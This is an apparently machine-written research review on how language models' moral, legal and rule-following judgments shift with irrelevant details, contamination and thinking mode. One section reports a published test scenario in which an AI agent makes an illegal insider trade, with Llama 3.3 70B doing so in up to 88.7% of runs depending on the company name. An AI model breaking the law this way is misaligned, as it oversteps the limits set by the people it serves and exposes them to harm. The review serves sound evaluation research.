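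Unpleasant stories raised the average probability of "wrong" from 11.9% to 33.1% for Qwen3 4B, and from 33.4% to 50.2% for Gemma 3 4B. Neutral stories raised it only to 16.9% and 35.0%, so most of the increase came from the mood of the story. Unpleasant stories raised the probability by 5 points for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 29.0% to 32.8% for GPT-4.1. But neutral stories raised it more for GPT-4.1, to 35.5%, so unpleasantness can't explain that model's change.

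A third experiment used 250 posts from the Reddit forum. Shaw and colleagues conclude that unpleasant stories generally made models more disapproving, because verdicts blaming both parties became more common. But those verdicts are rare, and the combined probability of blaming the poster, either alone or along with the other party, did not rise consistently. For Qwen3 4B, it fell from 51.8% to 18.7% after an unpleasant story and to 25.7% after a neutral one. After unpleasant stories, it also fell for Llama, rose from 16.2% to 25.5% for Gemma, and hardly changed for GPT-4.1. Unpleasant stories therefore made Qwen3 4B harsher about short descriptions of an act but more lenient toward people describing their own conduct.

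### Changing the company's name

A company's name is even less relevant to right and wrong than the judge's mood. Libert and colleagues varied a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2024, in which an AI system can make an illegal insider trade. They changed one kind of detail at a time: the names of the AI system, company, manager and stock; the names of the software tools; the formatting; or the wording. They also tried combinations. Seven models answered each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

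Llama 3.3 70B never broke the law under some company names and broke it in 88.7% of runs under others. Repeating identical batches of 300 runs changed a model's rate by only 3 to 10 percentage points, so randomness can't explain the gap. A tester who used only one name could have concluded that the model always obeys the law or that it usually breaks it, depending on the name.

The company name was not the strongest influence overall. Libert and colleagues compare the changes using Cramér's V, averaged over the four models that made the trade at least once. Cramér's V is 0 when every version produces the same rate of violations and 1 when the version completely determines the outcome.

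| Detail changed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Stock, tool names, AI system's name, manager's name | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Company name, formatting | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Wording and sentence structure, alone or with other changes | above 0.53 |

They suggest that the effect grows with the amount of text that changes. The company's name also appears in email addresses, so replacing it alters more of the prompt than replacing the manager's name does. If so, the company's name itself matters less than the Llama result implies.

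Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b made no illegal trades in 27,000 trials. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. These models may recognize that insider trading is wrong however a tester presents it, or their training may have taught them to recognize this published scenario and refuse it. Testing more changes of name or wording can't show which explanation is right, because every version keeps the structure of the original, and a model that had learned that structure would refuse them all.

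Changing the scenario's structure would be more informative. If the information were already public, the trade would be lawful, and a model that understood the rule could go ahead, while one that had only learned to refuse this type of story might still decline. An unfamiliar case of the same wrong, with no stocks or merger tips, would test for the opposite error of permitting what the rule forbids. Without these tests, zero violations in the published scenario can't distinguish a model that understands the rule from one that always answers "forbidden".

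Libert and colleagues' new scenarios provide only indirect evidence. In these scenarios, paraphrasing changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the measured action by up to 99 percentage points, and the rate for GPT-5.4 by up to 97. These are newer models from the same two companies, so the perfect record on insider trading doesn't reflect steadiness in general. But the new scenarios offer two defensible choices, whereas insider trading is plainly illegal, so a principled agent could waver in them without ever wavering on insider trading.

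### "I don't think I did anything wrong here"

The lines that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to Reddit posts to sway the verdict are harder to classify as irrelevant than company names are. Three of the lines count against the storyteller and three count in the storyteller's favor.

| Example of the added line | Intended effect | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | more blame | 12.1% |
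| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | more blame | 11.6% |
| "I feel like I messed up here" | more blame | 10.5% |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | less blame | 11.0% |
| "They've done this kind of thing before" | less blame | 10.6% |
| "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | less blame | 9.1% |

The flip rates are similar, so the direction of the flips is more revealing. The lines meant to increase blame changed 1,931 verdicts from clearing the storyteller to blaming them, and 601 the other way. The lines meant to reduce blame also turned more verdicts against the storyteller (1,404) than in favor (938). Editing in general does not cause this shift, because the surface edits turned only 239 verdicts against the storyteller and 490 in favor, calculated by subtracting the other groups from the paper's totals.

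The admission that it wasn't the first time suggests that the other person may have put up with several outbursts, though it is weaker evidence about whether this particular reaction was justified. Friends' opinions are weak evidence, since the friends probably heard only the storyteller's version. Yet their disapproval produced the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts that blame the storyteller alone by 4.3 percentage points.

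Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to a story raised the share of verdicts blaming the storyteller alone by 1.9 percentage points, even though the line adds no fact about what happened. A model that simply agreed with the user would blame the storyteller less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as suspicious.

In one example, the storyteller's girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asks for an Earl Grey, the storyteller asks whether she is sure and nudges her to reconsider, and she feels judged. Three of the four models originally found nobody at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The edit replaced the post's closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with a claim that the storyteller had done nothing wrong. Three of the models then blamed only the storyteller, and Claude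 3.7 Sonnet called the behavior paternalistic.

However, the edit also removed a question that showed some doubt. The instructions for this kind of edit were to remove or replace contrary statements such as "I probably overreacted". In another printed example, the edit deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Many people consider remorse when they judge a quarrel, so the extra blame may come from the lost remorse rather than the added self-defense. Adding the line without changing the rest of the post would separate the two effects, although the result might read as contradictory.

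Even a detail that only adds to the story could matter, depending on whether the model is judging the act or the person. Asking someone whether she really wants the tea is the same act whatever the storyteller later thinks of it. But "Am I the asshole?" is also a question about the person, and somebody who dismisses a partner's complaint may seem worse than somebody who worries about it. We could be more confident that a changed verdict is an error if the test asked only about the act.

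The verdict on the tea case is also unusually unstable. Across 11 edits and four models, it flipped 26 of 44 times, and only three of those flips came from the line about having done nothing wrong. The case shows how easily a borderline verdict can flip, but it is a poor guide to how strongly a poster's self-defense affects an ordinary case.

### When a statute decides what is relevant

Shaw and colleagues checked their stories by hand but still warn that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. Legal rules offer a way around this because statutes specify which facts count. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, divide changes to Chinese criminal cases into those that should alter the outcome, such as a different intent or a larger sum of money, and those that should not, such as the defendant's wealth. Their scheme also handles the line about a repeated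 offense better than a moral test can, because it treats unrelated earlier behavior as irrelevant but recidivism, which the law defines, as a fact that can change the outcome.

Chen and colleagues' results are harder to use. When they added legally irrelevant material to cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept the same set of applicable statutes in only 5.7% of them. But that material was hostile and could include invented legal authorities or instructions to reach a certain verdict, so the figure measures resistance to manipulation. Their score for responding to relevant changes is also flawed. Their formula counts any change of answer, so a model that picked statutes at random would score very well. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 on it and 0.69 on a separate measure of whether the new statutes were correct.

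*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) adds irrelevant facts that aren't meant to manipulate the model to problems in American bankruptcy law. This law lets a debtor protect certain property from creditors, for example up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. Where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing determines which state's rules apply. A legal professional approved the sentence templates, and a program computes the best lawful way to protect the property, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about relevance.

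In one problem, a married couple moves from Arizona to Wisconsin. One of them then spends 28 days back in Arizona on a boating course and rents a berth for a boat. The facts also mention an $8,150 savings account in the debtor's name that belongs to a nephew. Neither detail affects the answer, because the trip doesn't change where the couple live and the money isn't theirs.

Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on problems with and without irrelevant facts. The three strongest reasoning models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost little or nothing on the first four kinds of task, such as naming the exemptions that cover each item. On the last, which requires a complete plan for protecting all the property, every reasoning model did substantially worse when the same irrelevant sentences were added. Passing a distractor test on short questions therefore doesn't show that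 a model will ignore the same distractors in a long problem.

They also added opinions with no legal force, such as statements about whether an item is exempt. These resemble the storyteller's claim to have done nothing wrong, but here the rule makes them irrelevant. On the hardest task, irrelevant facts hurt performance more than opinions did.

"Distractor" is a slightly misleading word for the boating course and the nephew's account. A model can ignore the weather without knowing any law, but to dismiss the account it has to work out who owns the money. Some of the lost points may come from errors in that step rather than a failure to ignore something. *RuleArena* (2024) reports that adding tax forms filled with zeros, which bring in rules that don't apply, significantly lowered models' scores on tax problems. Meaningless filler, added to control for the extra length, lowered scores only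 slightly. Material that looks relevant was therefore more harmful than length alone. Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite pattern, with a story about hair causing most of the drop.

Many robustness tests add the easier kind of detail, which is unrelated to the dispute. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, added descriptions of scenery to legal multiple-choice questions, deliberately giving the models a best case. It suggests, but did not test, that the facts such people really include, which are related to the dispute but legally immaterial, would hurt the models' performance more.

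Using rules to fix which details are relevant also narrows what a test can measure. To give each problem one correct answer, Servantez and colleagues left out exemptions that depend on whether something is "reasonably necessary". A court applying that standard has to decide which facts about the debtor's life matter, much as a reader of the tea post has to decide whether the storyteller's attitude matters.

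## Testing on unseen material: contamination and novel scenarios

A model can pass any of the tests described so far because the questions were in its training data. How much this undermines a test depends on which material the model was trained on.

### Answers, texts and forms

Contamination is worst when a model has seen both a test item and its answer. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) say that such a leak from the test set completely invalidates an experiment. Reddit posts are vulnerable to this because strangers' verdicts appear directly below each post. A model may also have seen an item's text without the answer, which Sainz and colleagues call raw text contamination. This happens when a tester takes a case from an ethics journal and adds her own question.

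A model that has seen neither the test items nor their answers may still know the form of the task. Sainz and colleagues describe a similar problem, leaked guidelines, in which a model has seen the instructions and worked examples written for the people who label the data. The form of normative tests is often widely known. For example, anyone who has read about Wason's card task knows to turn over the card showing that the condition is met and the card showing that the consequence is broken. Abe and colleagues wrote new rules about guards and visitors, so a model is unlikely to recall the answers, but the form of the task is familiar.

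A model that still picks the right cards when "not" moves to a different part of the rule has some ability, just as a child who has learned long division isn't cheating when she divides two new numbers. But testers go wrong when they treat the model's score as evidence of how it handles rules outside the four-card task.

A researcher who tests a commercial model may also be giving its developer the test questions to train on. Sainz and colleagues point out that companies have strong reasons to study what users type and to retrain their models on tasks the models do badly.

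In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much leaked answers can raise benchmark scores. They trained ten open models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on the questions and answers of five benchmarks. Three passes over TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, raised accuracy by 13 to 54 points, depending on the model. The same training on a sample of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark that includes questions about moral scenarios, raised accuracy by 4 to 19 points.

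Detecting a leak that has already happened is harder. Sun and colleagues first screened 14 models with three published detection methods and dropped four of the models. One method hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to supply it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B reproduced so much of the hidden text on school science questions that it must have seen many of them. Another method checks whether a model finds the questions more predictable in their published order than in a shuffled one, and flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05. The larger Qwen2.5 14B narrowly passed, with p-values of 0.053 on TruthfulQA and 0.057 on a set of math problems. Chance alone would produce a few values near 0.05 in so many tests, so these two don't show whether the model had seen the questions, but passing this test is clearly weak evidence that a model hasn't.

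### Posts newer than the model

The cleanest defense against contamination is to test a model on posts written after its training data ended. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used the same Reddit forum as van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 replies, and state that the posts were newer than the training data of the GPT models they tested. If so, a model whose verdict matches the crowd's can't have learned it from the replies.

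The model's answer can still come from similar threads, since people presumably post much the same quarrels about weddings, rent and in-laws on the forum every year. The date therefore rules out that the model memorized the post or its answer, but not that it was trained on similar cases.

The defense also works only for a time, because newer models' training data probably includes the 2024 posts. A newer model's higher score on them could reflect better judgment or prior exposure. Testers can collect new posts for each new model, but scores from different tests are harder to compare.

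### Recognizing the forum

As further precautions, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon and layout, then had it check three times whether each retelling seemed to come from that forum. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2% of the posts) that it never flagged.

The figure shows how recognizable the forum is, but it isn't evidence that the model remembered any verdicts. The posts were newer than the model, so it must have recognized the genre, in which somebody describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini may also just have tended to say yes. If it had said yes at random 58% of the time, 7.2% of posts would have survived three questions (0.416 cubed). To tell the two apart, a tester would have to ask the same question about quarrels from another source, such as a newspaper advice column, and count how often the model wrongly said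 yes.

Recognition can help a model that remembers nothing about the post. On this forum, 63% of verdicts clear the storyteller and 27% blame them. A model that recognized the source and always cleared the storyteller would agree with 70% of those verdicts without reading the story. Hiding the source makes sense as a guard against this shortcut, though it didn't remove the habit. On the dilemmas that divided people most, Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable". (The perfect scores on the published insider-trading scenario are open to the same doubt.)

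The precautions also had drawbacks. The surviving 7.2% of posts are the least typical of the forum, and the models judged retellings while people judged the original posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings often drew a different verdict, though their instructions had also changed. The GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by 25 percentage points on average, and by 34 on the most divisive dilemmas. Some of that gap may come from facts that GPT-4o-mini left out of the retellings. Running the models on the original posts as well would show how much.

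### Hard items can be familiar ones

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the risk of contamination in *CLASH* by selecting sources for difficulty. Their 345 dilemmas come from public websites, including a medical ethics journal and a university's collection of business cases. For each dilemma, they describe a Character A with certain values and ask whether A would find a particular action acceptable. The model answers yes, no or ambiguous. To select the websites, they tested GPT-4o on sample items and kept only those sites on which it scored below 60% in at least one category of character.

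GPT-4o could have memorized the journal's page and still failed, because the page contains nothing about Character A. This undermines what seems to be the reasoning, that a model would do well on cases it had seen. In one category, A is equally committed to both of the conflicting values, so the right answer is "ambiguous". GPT-4o got 38% of these items right in the finished dataset, where guessing would get 33%. A website could have been accepted just because GPT-4o was reluctant to answer "ambiguous", even if the model knew its cases well.

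The better protection in *CLASH* is that its answers depend on text that Lee and colleagues added. They tested this unintentionally when they had GPT-4o summarize the dilemmas and asked six open models the questions again. Accuracy changed by 0.65 points on the main question, 1.25 on whether A would feel discomfort, and 0.69 on how A's view had changed over time. Lee and colleagues stress that these differences are statistically significant and take them as proof that the long versions matter. But such small differences suggest that the models answer mostly from the description of A, in which case remembering the published case would help very little. The drawback is that the test measures whether a model can work out what a person with stated values would think, which is quite different from judging the case.

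Using one model's failures to select material also skews comparisons between models. Some of GPT-4o's errors on the sample items were probably specific to that model, so the finished dataset is likely to be a little harder for it than for an equally good model.

### Repairs that change the question

Testers who don't want to discard a good benchmark can edit it. Sun and colleagues compared 20 ways of doing this on two measures. Let H be the share of questions on which two runs have different results, one right and the other wrong. Then

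fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original questions, clean model on edited questions)

resistance = 1 − H(clean model on edited questions, contaminated model on edited questions)

High fidelity means that the edited test gives the same results as the original. High resistance means that training on the original questions no longer changes the results. The table shows averages over the ten models on MMLU, where "contaminated" means trained for three passes over the original questions and answers.

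| Edit | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Shuffle the answer options | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Reword, add context and options, and shuffle | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Write a new question on the same topic, testing basic knowledge | 0.655 | 0.965 |

Replacing words with synonyms preserved the original test but did almost nothing about contamination. New questions dealt with contamination, but they no longer tested the same thing. Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing method does well on both measures.

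Fidelity scores need careful interpretation, however. Shuffling the answer options doesn't change the question, yet it changed the result on almost a fifth of the MMLU questions. This reflects instability in the models, not a fault in the edit. Chance also inflates fidelity, as it does the agreement between two raters. A model that gets 70% right on each of two unrelated tests will have matching results on 58% of paired questions, so 0.655 may not be far above the fidelity of unrelated questions.

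The most resistant kind of edit also produced the clearest failure on a normative item. The original MMLU question gives two short confessions, one from a person who left a hotel iron on for the housekeepers to deal with and one from a person who abandoned a family in a midlife crisis. The model must say which person did something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards, and the correct answer is both. GPT-4o turned this into a question about the philosophical definition of "moral wrong" in contemporary ethics. It marked as correct the option that an action is wrong if it violates a universal law that applies to everyone without exception. A human expert instead chose the option that an action is wrong if it goes against principles of fairness and justice universally recognized in a society.

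Sun and colleagues print this as an example of a wrong answer in the key, but the question itself is the bigger problem. The original asks for a verdict on two acts, while the new one asks for a definition, and a model could be good at one but not the other. The expert's answer is also open to dispute, since contemporary ethics has no agreed definition. Philosophers who think slavery was wrong even in societies that approved of it would reject it. The new item does do well on the resistance measure, because remembering the iron and the midlife crisis doesn't help a model answer it.

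Edits meant to preserve a question's meaning can also change its correct answer. One TruthfulQA item asks at what age you can vote. An edit that added background inserted "in the United States", which made the original answer wrong. Questions about what is permitted can have this problem because the rule that applies depends on the place.

### Invented rules

If a tester invents a rule, the model can't have read it before, and the correct answer follows from the rule itself. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on both real and invented statutes. The model beat the best published results on an established set of questions about American tax law, but did badly on straightforward questions about short, simple invented statutes. Its success on the real law was therefore weak evidence that it could apply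 a statute it had never seen.

GPT-3 is long out of date. GPT-4o did nearly as well on Ozeki and colleagues' nonsense problems as on their believable ones, so it could mostly reason about duties with meaningless content. But those problems require only one step from a single premise, while applying a statute usually also involves following definitions and cross-references, so GPT-4o's result isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's.

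Once an invented rule is published, testers can no longer assume that models haven't seen it. RepliQA, one of the five benchmarks in Sun and colleagues' experiment, consists of questions about made-up people and places. Its makers released it in December 2024, so none of the ten models could have known the answers. After three training passes over the questions and answers, accuracy rose by 93 points for the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-1.5 and by only 2 for Falcon3 10B. To keep the rules unseen, a tester can have a program write a new statute for every run, so that only the form of the task can leak.

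Inventing test scenarios works for deontic reasoning but not for the rest of normative reasoning. A tester can stipulate that nobody may whistle after dark in an imaginary town, then mark answers about who has broken the rule. She can't stipulate that whistling is wrong, so new moral cases need judges to assess the answers.

### Finding what matters in a new story

*Discerning What Matters* compares published moral cases with new ones, using human judges. For the first experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from four published collections, including the textbook dilemma of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. For each case, six models listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one matters, recommended an action, and said what else they would want to know. Twenty-two members of the public did the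 same for three cases each, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case.

Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. A Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a score, β, for each model, with the human answers set to 0:

chance that the model's answer beats the human one = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A score of 0.33 means the model wins 58% of the time, and a score of −0.35 means it wins 41%. On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five tasks.

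The 12 cases in the second experiment came from an unpublished collection of 351 stories. The researchers selected 30, changed the names, and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant details. An expert in moral philosophy then picked the best 12. In one of them, Julian's family is celebrating his grandmother's 80th birthday in a restaurant when a waiter brings grilled octopus. Julian has just finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. The story also mentions candles, silverware and raised glasses, but it doesn't point out that an octopus's intelligence could be a reason not to eat it. In a published case, by contrast, a reviewer named Emma has to choose between criticizing a harmful product and keeping a good relationship with the company that makes it, and the question states both considerations.

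The table shows the results for identifying morally relevant features, with the chance of beating the human answer in brackets.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
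| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Scores for weighing the features changed similarly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from +0.18 on the published cases to −0.34 on the new ones, and Gemini fell to −0.17. On the new cases, no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than people at naming missing information. The researchers conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the case writers had already picked out what matters.

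That explanation is plausible, but the experiments changed several things at once. The new cases were unpublished, so the models couldn't remember them, but they were also cluttered and free of loaded words. Either change could have lowered the scores. Adding clutter to the published cases and testing the new ones without it would separate the effects. The second experiment also used new human answers and new judges. Of the new judges, 73% were from the United Kingdom, whereas 69% of the judges in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada. The human answers define the zero point, so stronger ones would have lowered every model's score.

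Another complication is that GPT-4o helped write the new cases, and it may find it easier to pick out what matters in a text it has edited. It held up on these cases while three other models fell behind, but o1 and Llama 3.3 also held up.

The reported p-values also look too small. In the second experiment, 586 people made five comparisons each, for a total of 2,930, which implies a standard error of about 0.10 for each score (this calculation is not in the paper). DeepSeek's −0.14 could then easily be due to chance, and Gemini's −0.21 would only just be significant. The published significance levels fit a standard error of about 0.07, roughly what counting every comparison twice would give, though there may be another explanation. With the same correction, the leads of GPT-4o and o1 on the published cases would still be significant, but those of DeepSeek and Claude would not.

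Claude's −0.35 still holds after the correction. But each model gave one answer per case, so the result is based on 12 answers from Claude, and a few poor ones could account for much of it.

The judges had no answer key, so the scores show whose answers people preferred. The researchers acknowledge that style may have influenced the choice. They also recruited 12 professional philosophers to answer the new cases, again keeping the best answer to each, and the philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday cases like these. Or the judges, who were members of the public, may have been unable to see the difference, which would make the comparison between models and people doubtful as well.

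## Comparing models: size, reasoning training and thinking mode

People who ask whether better models give steadier verdicts may compare a large model with a small one, a reasoning model with an ordinary one, or the same model with thinking mode on and off. Only the last comparison keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) the same. Models that differ in size or reasoning training usually also differ in maker, training data and age, so a gap between their scores can have several causes.

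### Nine models on the card task

Abe and colleagues gave their card task to four reasoning models and five others, including two sizes of gpt-oss, two of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3. The table shows the percentage of the 80 deontic problems that each model solved. The last column measures word matching by showing how many percentage points more often a model turned over the card that could reveal a violation when the rule mentioned what was on that card. This gap is zero for a model that handles "not" correctly.

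| Model | Reasoning model | No examples | Two solved examples | Told to reason step by step | Word-matching gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 67.5% | 91.2% | not run | 45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 100.0% | 98.8% | not run | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 97.5% | 98.8% | not run | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 98.8% | 100.0% | not run | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 17.5% | 21.2% | 38.8% | 30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 58.8% | 78.7% | 43.8% | 27.5 |
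| Gemma 3 27B | no | 77.5% | 76.2% | 62.5% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 62.5% | 78.7% | 83.8% | 52.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | no | 36.2% | 38.8% | 57.5% | 75 |

Without examples, the larger model did better in every family, though the two Qwen3 models differ by a single problem. Across families, size predicts little. Llama 3.3 70B solved 12 fewer problems than Gemma 3 27B and 28 fewer than Qwen3-14B, which is a fifth of its size. OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 both have 32 billion parameters, but one solved 36% of the problems and the other 99%. Llama also relied on matching words more than any Gemma model did. (The smallest Gemma has a modest gap only because it rarely picked the revealing card at all.)

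The ranking also depends on the prompt. Gemma 3 27B scored 15 points higher than Llama when the prompt had no examples. It scored 21 points lower than Llama when Abe and colleagues told both models to reason step by step. That instruction raised the scores of three models by 21 points each and lowered those of the two larger Gemmas by 15.

Three of the four reasoning models solved nearly everything, but some of their lead probably comes from having more room to work. Abe and colleagues let the reasoning models write at least 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, while the other models had 10 unless the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When it did, Llama scored higher than gpt-oss-20b did without examples, though lower than gpt-oss-20b did with them. To separate the effect of room from that of reasoning training, a tester would need the same model with and without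 the training, and none of the nine comes in such a pair.

Moral benchmarks show similar gaps between models of about the same size. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested three models on 400 items from each of three benchmarks. On Moral Stories, where a model reads a short narrative and picks the more moral of two actions, GPT-5 got 98.8% right, Llama 3.3 70B 74.8% and Qwen2.5 72B 49.9%. On Social Chemistry 101, where models rate social situations on a five-point scale, all three scored between 50.2% and 56.8%.

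Qwen's 49.9% on Moral Stories is no better than chance, and it is hard to believe that a model of that size can't tell a moral act from an immoral one. When the same model judged Reddit posts for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, it agreed with each of the other three models well above chance, with a kappa of at least 0.32. On Moral Stories it may have favored one position or label, since a model that always picks the first option scores 50% on a balanced test. Asking each question in both orders would settle this. Until then, the 25-point gap between Qwen and Llama is poor evidence that Llama has better moral judgment.

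### Reasoning models on the Reddit posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on the 1,200 posts they had used to compare protocols. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Overall, 19.4% of verdicts flipped, with rates ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ. They compare the overall rate with the 22% to 28% of ordinary models' verdicts that changed when the instructions moved, and with the 12.4% that changed when the posts were edited. They conclude that deliberation doesn't remove the instability.

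Neither comparison is quite fair, and it isn't clear which one applies, because the paper discusses the figure as sensitivity to protocol but breaks it down by type of edit. If the flips came from changing the protocol, the reasoning models should be compared with the ordinary models on the same 1,200 posts. The ordinary models disagreed with themselves 32.4% of the time across the structured formats, so the reasoning models were steadier. If the flips came from editing the posts, the 12.4% is the wrong figure to compare against because it comes from the full collection, which has a larger share of steady verdicts than the 1,200 posts.

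### Re-checking and hard cases

Three of the four reasoning models show their reasoning traces, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 of them. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label whether the model re-checked its conclusion in each trace, for example by testing it against the facts or considering another interpretation. Gemini's labels matched those of human raters in 87% of the traces used to check it. It labeled 45.8% of all traces as containing re-checking.

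Verdicts were less stable when the reasoning traces included re-checking. When traces included re-checking under all three protocols, the verdicts agreed across protocols 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when no trace did. Different models also agreed with each other much less on the heavily re-checked posts (24.6%) than on the others (81.7%).

Verdicts may be less stable in the cases a model re-checks even if re-checking has no effect, because hard cases could cause both re-checking and instability. Suppose a test has 100 clear cases and 100 hard ones, and a model re-checks 20 of the clear cases and 70 of the hard ones. Its verdict stays the same in 90% of clear cases and 50% of hard ones, whether or not it re-checks. Among the 90 re-checked cases, 18 clear and 35 hard verdicts are stable, or 59%. Among the other 110, 72 clear and 15 hard verdicts are stable, or 79%. The 20-point gap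 comes entirely from the re-checked cases being harder on average.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mostly favor this explanation. They point out that when one model re-checked a post, the others re-checked the same post 85.2% of the time, which suggests that the post prompted the re-checking. But if this figure means that at least one of the two other models re-checked, and each does so 45.8% of the time at random, chance alone would give about 71%. They also describe QwQ's reasoning as performative, because it re-checked the most (63%) and flipped the most, cycling through alternatives with interjections such as "but wait". That may be right, but the evidence comes from only one model of three, and QwQ differs from the others in more than how often it re-checks. A direct test would run the same model on the same posts and instruct it to re-check on half of its runs.

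Huang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a related question, whether models answer more accurately when they keep to one ethical theory. They asked models to reason in four steps, and another model scored how much each step drew on each of five theories, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics. Answers that kept the same leading theory throughout were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those that switched at every step. For GPT-5 the gap was 6.7 points. They then had six OpenAI models answer 100 scenarios in steps, and accuracy fell from 60.8% when the models could mix theories to 53.4% when they had to keep to one. Without the steps, accuracy was about 54% in both conditions. Consistency was therefore associated with slightly better answers, but imposing it did not improve them. However, being assigned a theory is different from settling on one, and the 53.4%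 is an average over all five theories, including ones that may suit the case badly.

Huang and colleagues also report that models were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion on cases where their reasoning often switched theories. The difficulty of those cases could explain this too.

### One hundred scenarios with thinking on and off

Turning thinking on and off in the same model avoids many of these problems. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur gave five models 100 scenarios. Fifteen are trolley problems, in which somebody must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Another 25 cover topics such as loyalty and authority, 20 form ten paraphrase pairs, 30 form ten trios that vary the people involved, and 10 concern current issues such as predictive policing. Each model answered each scenario three times with thinking on and three times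 with it off, stating whether the act was permissible and which ethical theory it was applying. Madur took the majority verdict.

Agreement between the five models hardly changed. Madur measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on, each with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.87. The models could have changed many verdicts without agreeing any more or less with each other, so the table shows how each model's verdicts changed.

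| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Ethical theory changed | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts, off → on | Trios with differing verdicts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
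| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

Some of these changes are probably random. Depending on the model and mode, the three answers to the same question disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Even if a model chose at random on every scenario where its answer could vary, seven disagreements would imply only about five changed majority verdicts. The 8% and 9% for DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore more than chance would produce, the 6% for GPT-5.5 may or may not be, and the 1% for Claude and Gemini could easily be chance.

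Madur concludes that thinking changes the models' stated theory more often than their verdict. That is true of the raw counts, but a model chooses among six theory labels and only two verdicts, so the label has more ways to change. The label also varied on 4 to 22 scenarios when Madur repeated the same question, which covers the whole range of 9% to 19%.

### The 21 disputed scenarios

With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21, including one about pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley. On these 21, alpha was 0.08, close to chance. With thinking on, alpha rose to 0.23, and the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement improved on 10 scenarios, worsened on 4 and stayed the same on 7. A statistical test of the pair counts gives p = 0.026.

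Madur reports this only as a suggestive result. The analysis makes about 20 comparisons, so the usual correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0025. The confidence interval for the rise in alpha, −0.05 to 0.36, also includes zero.

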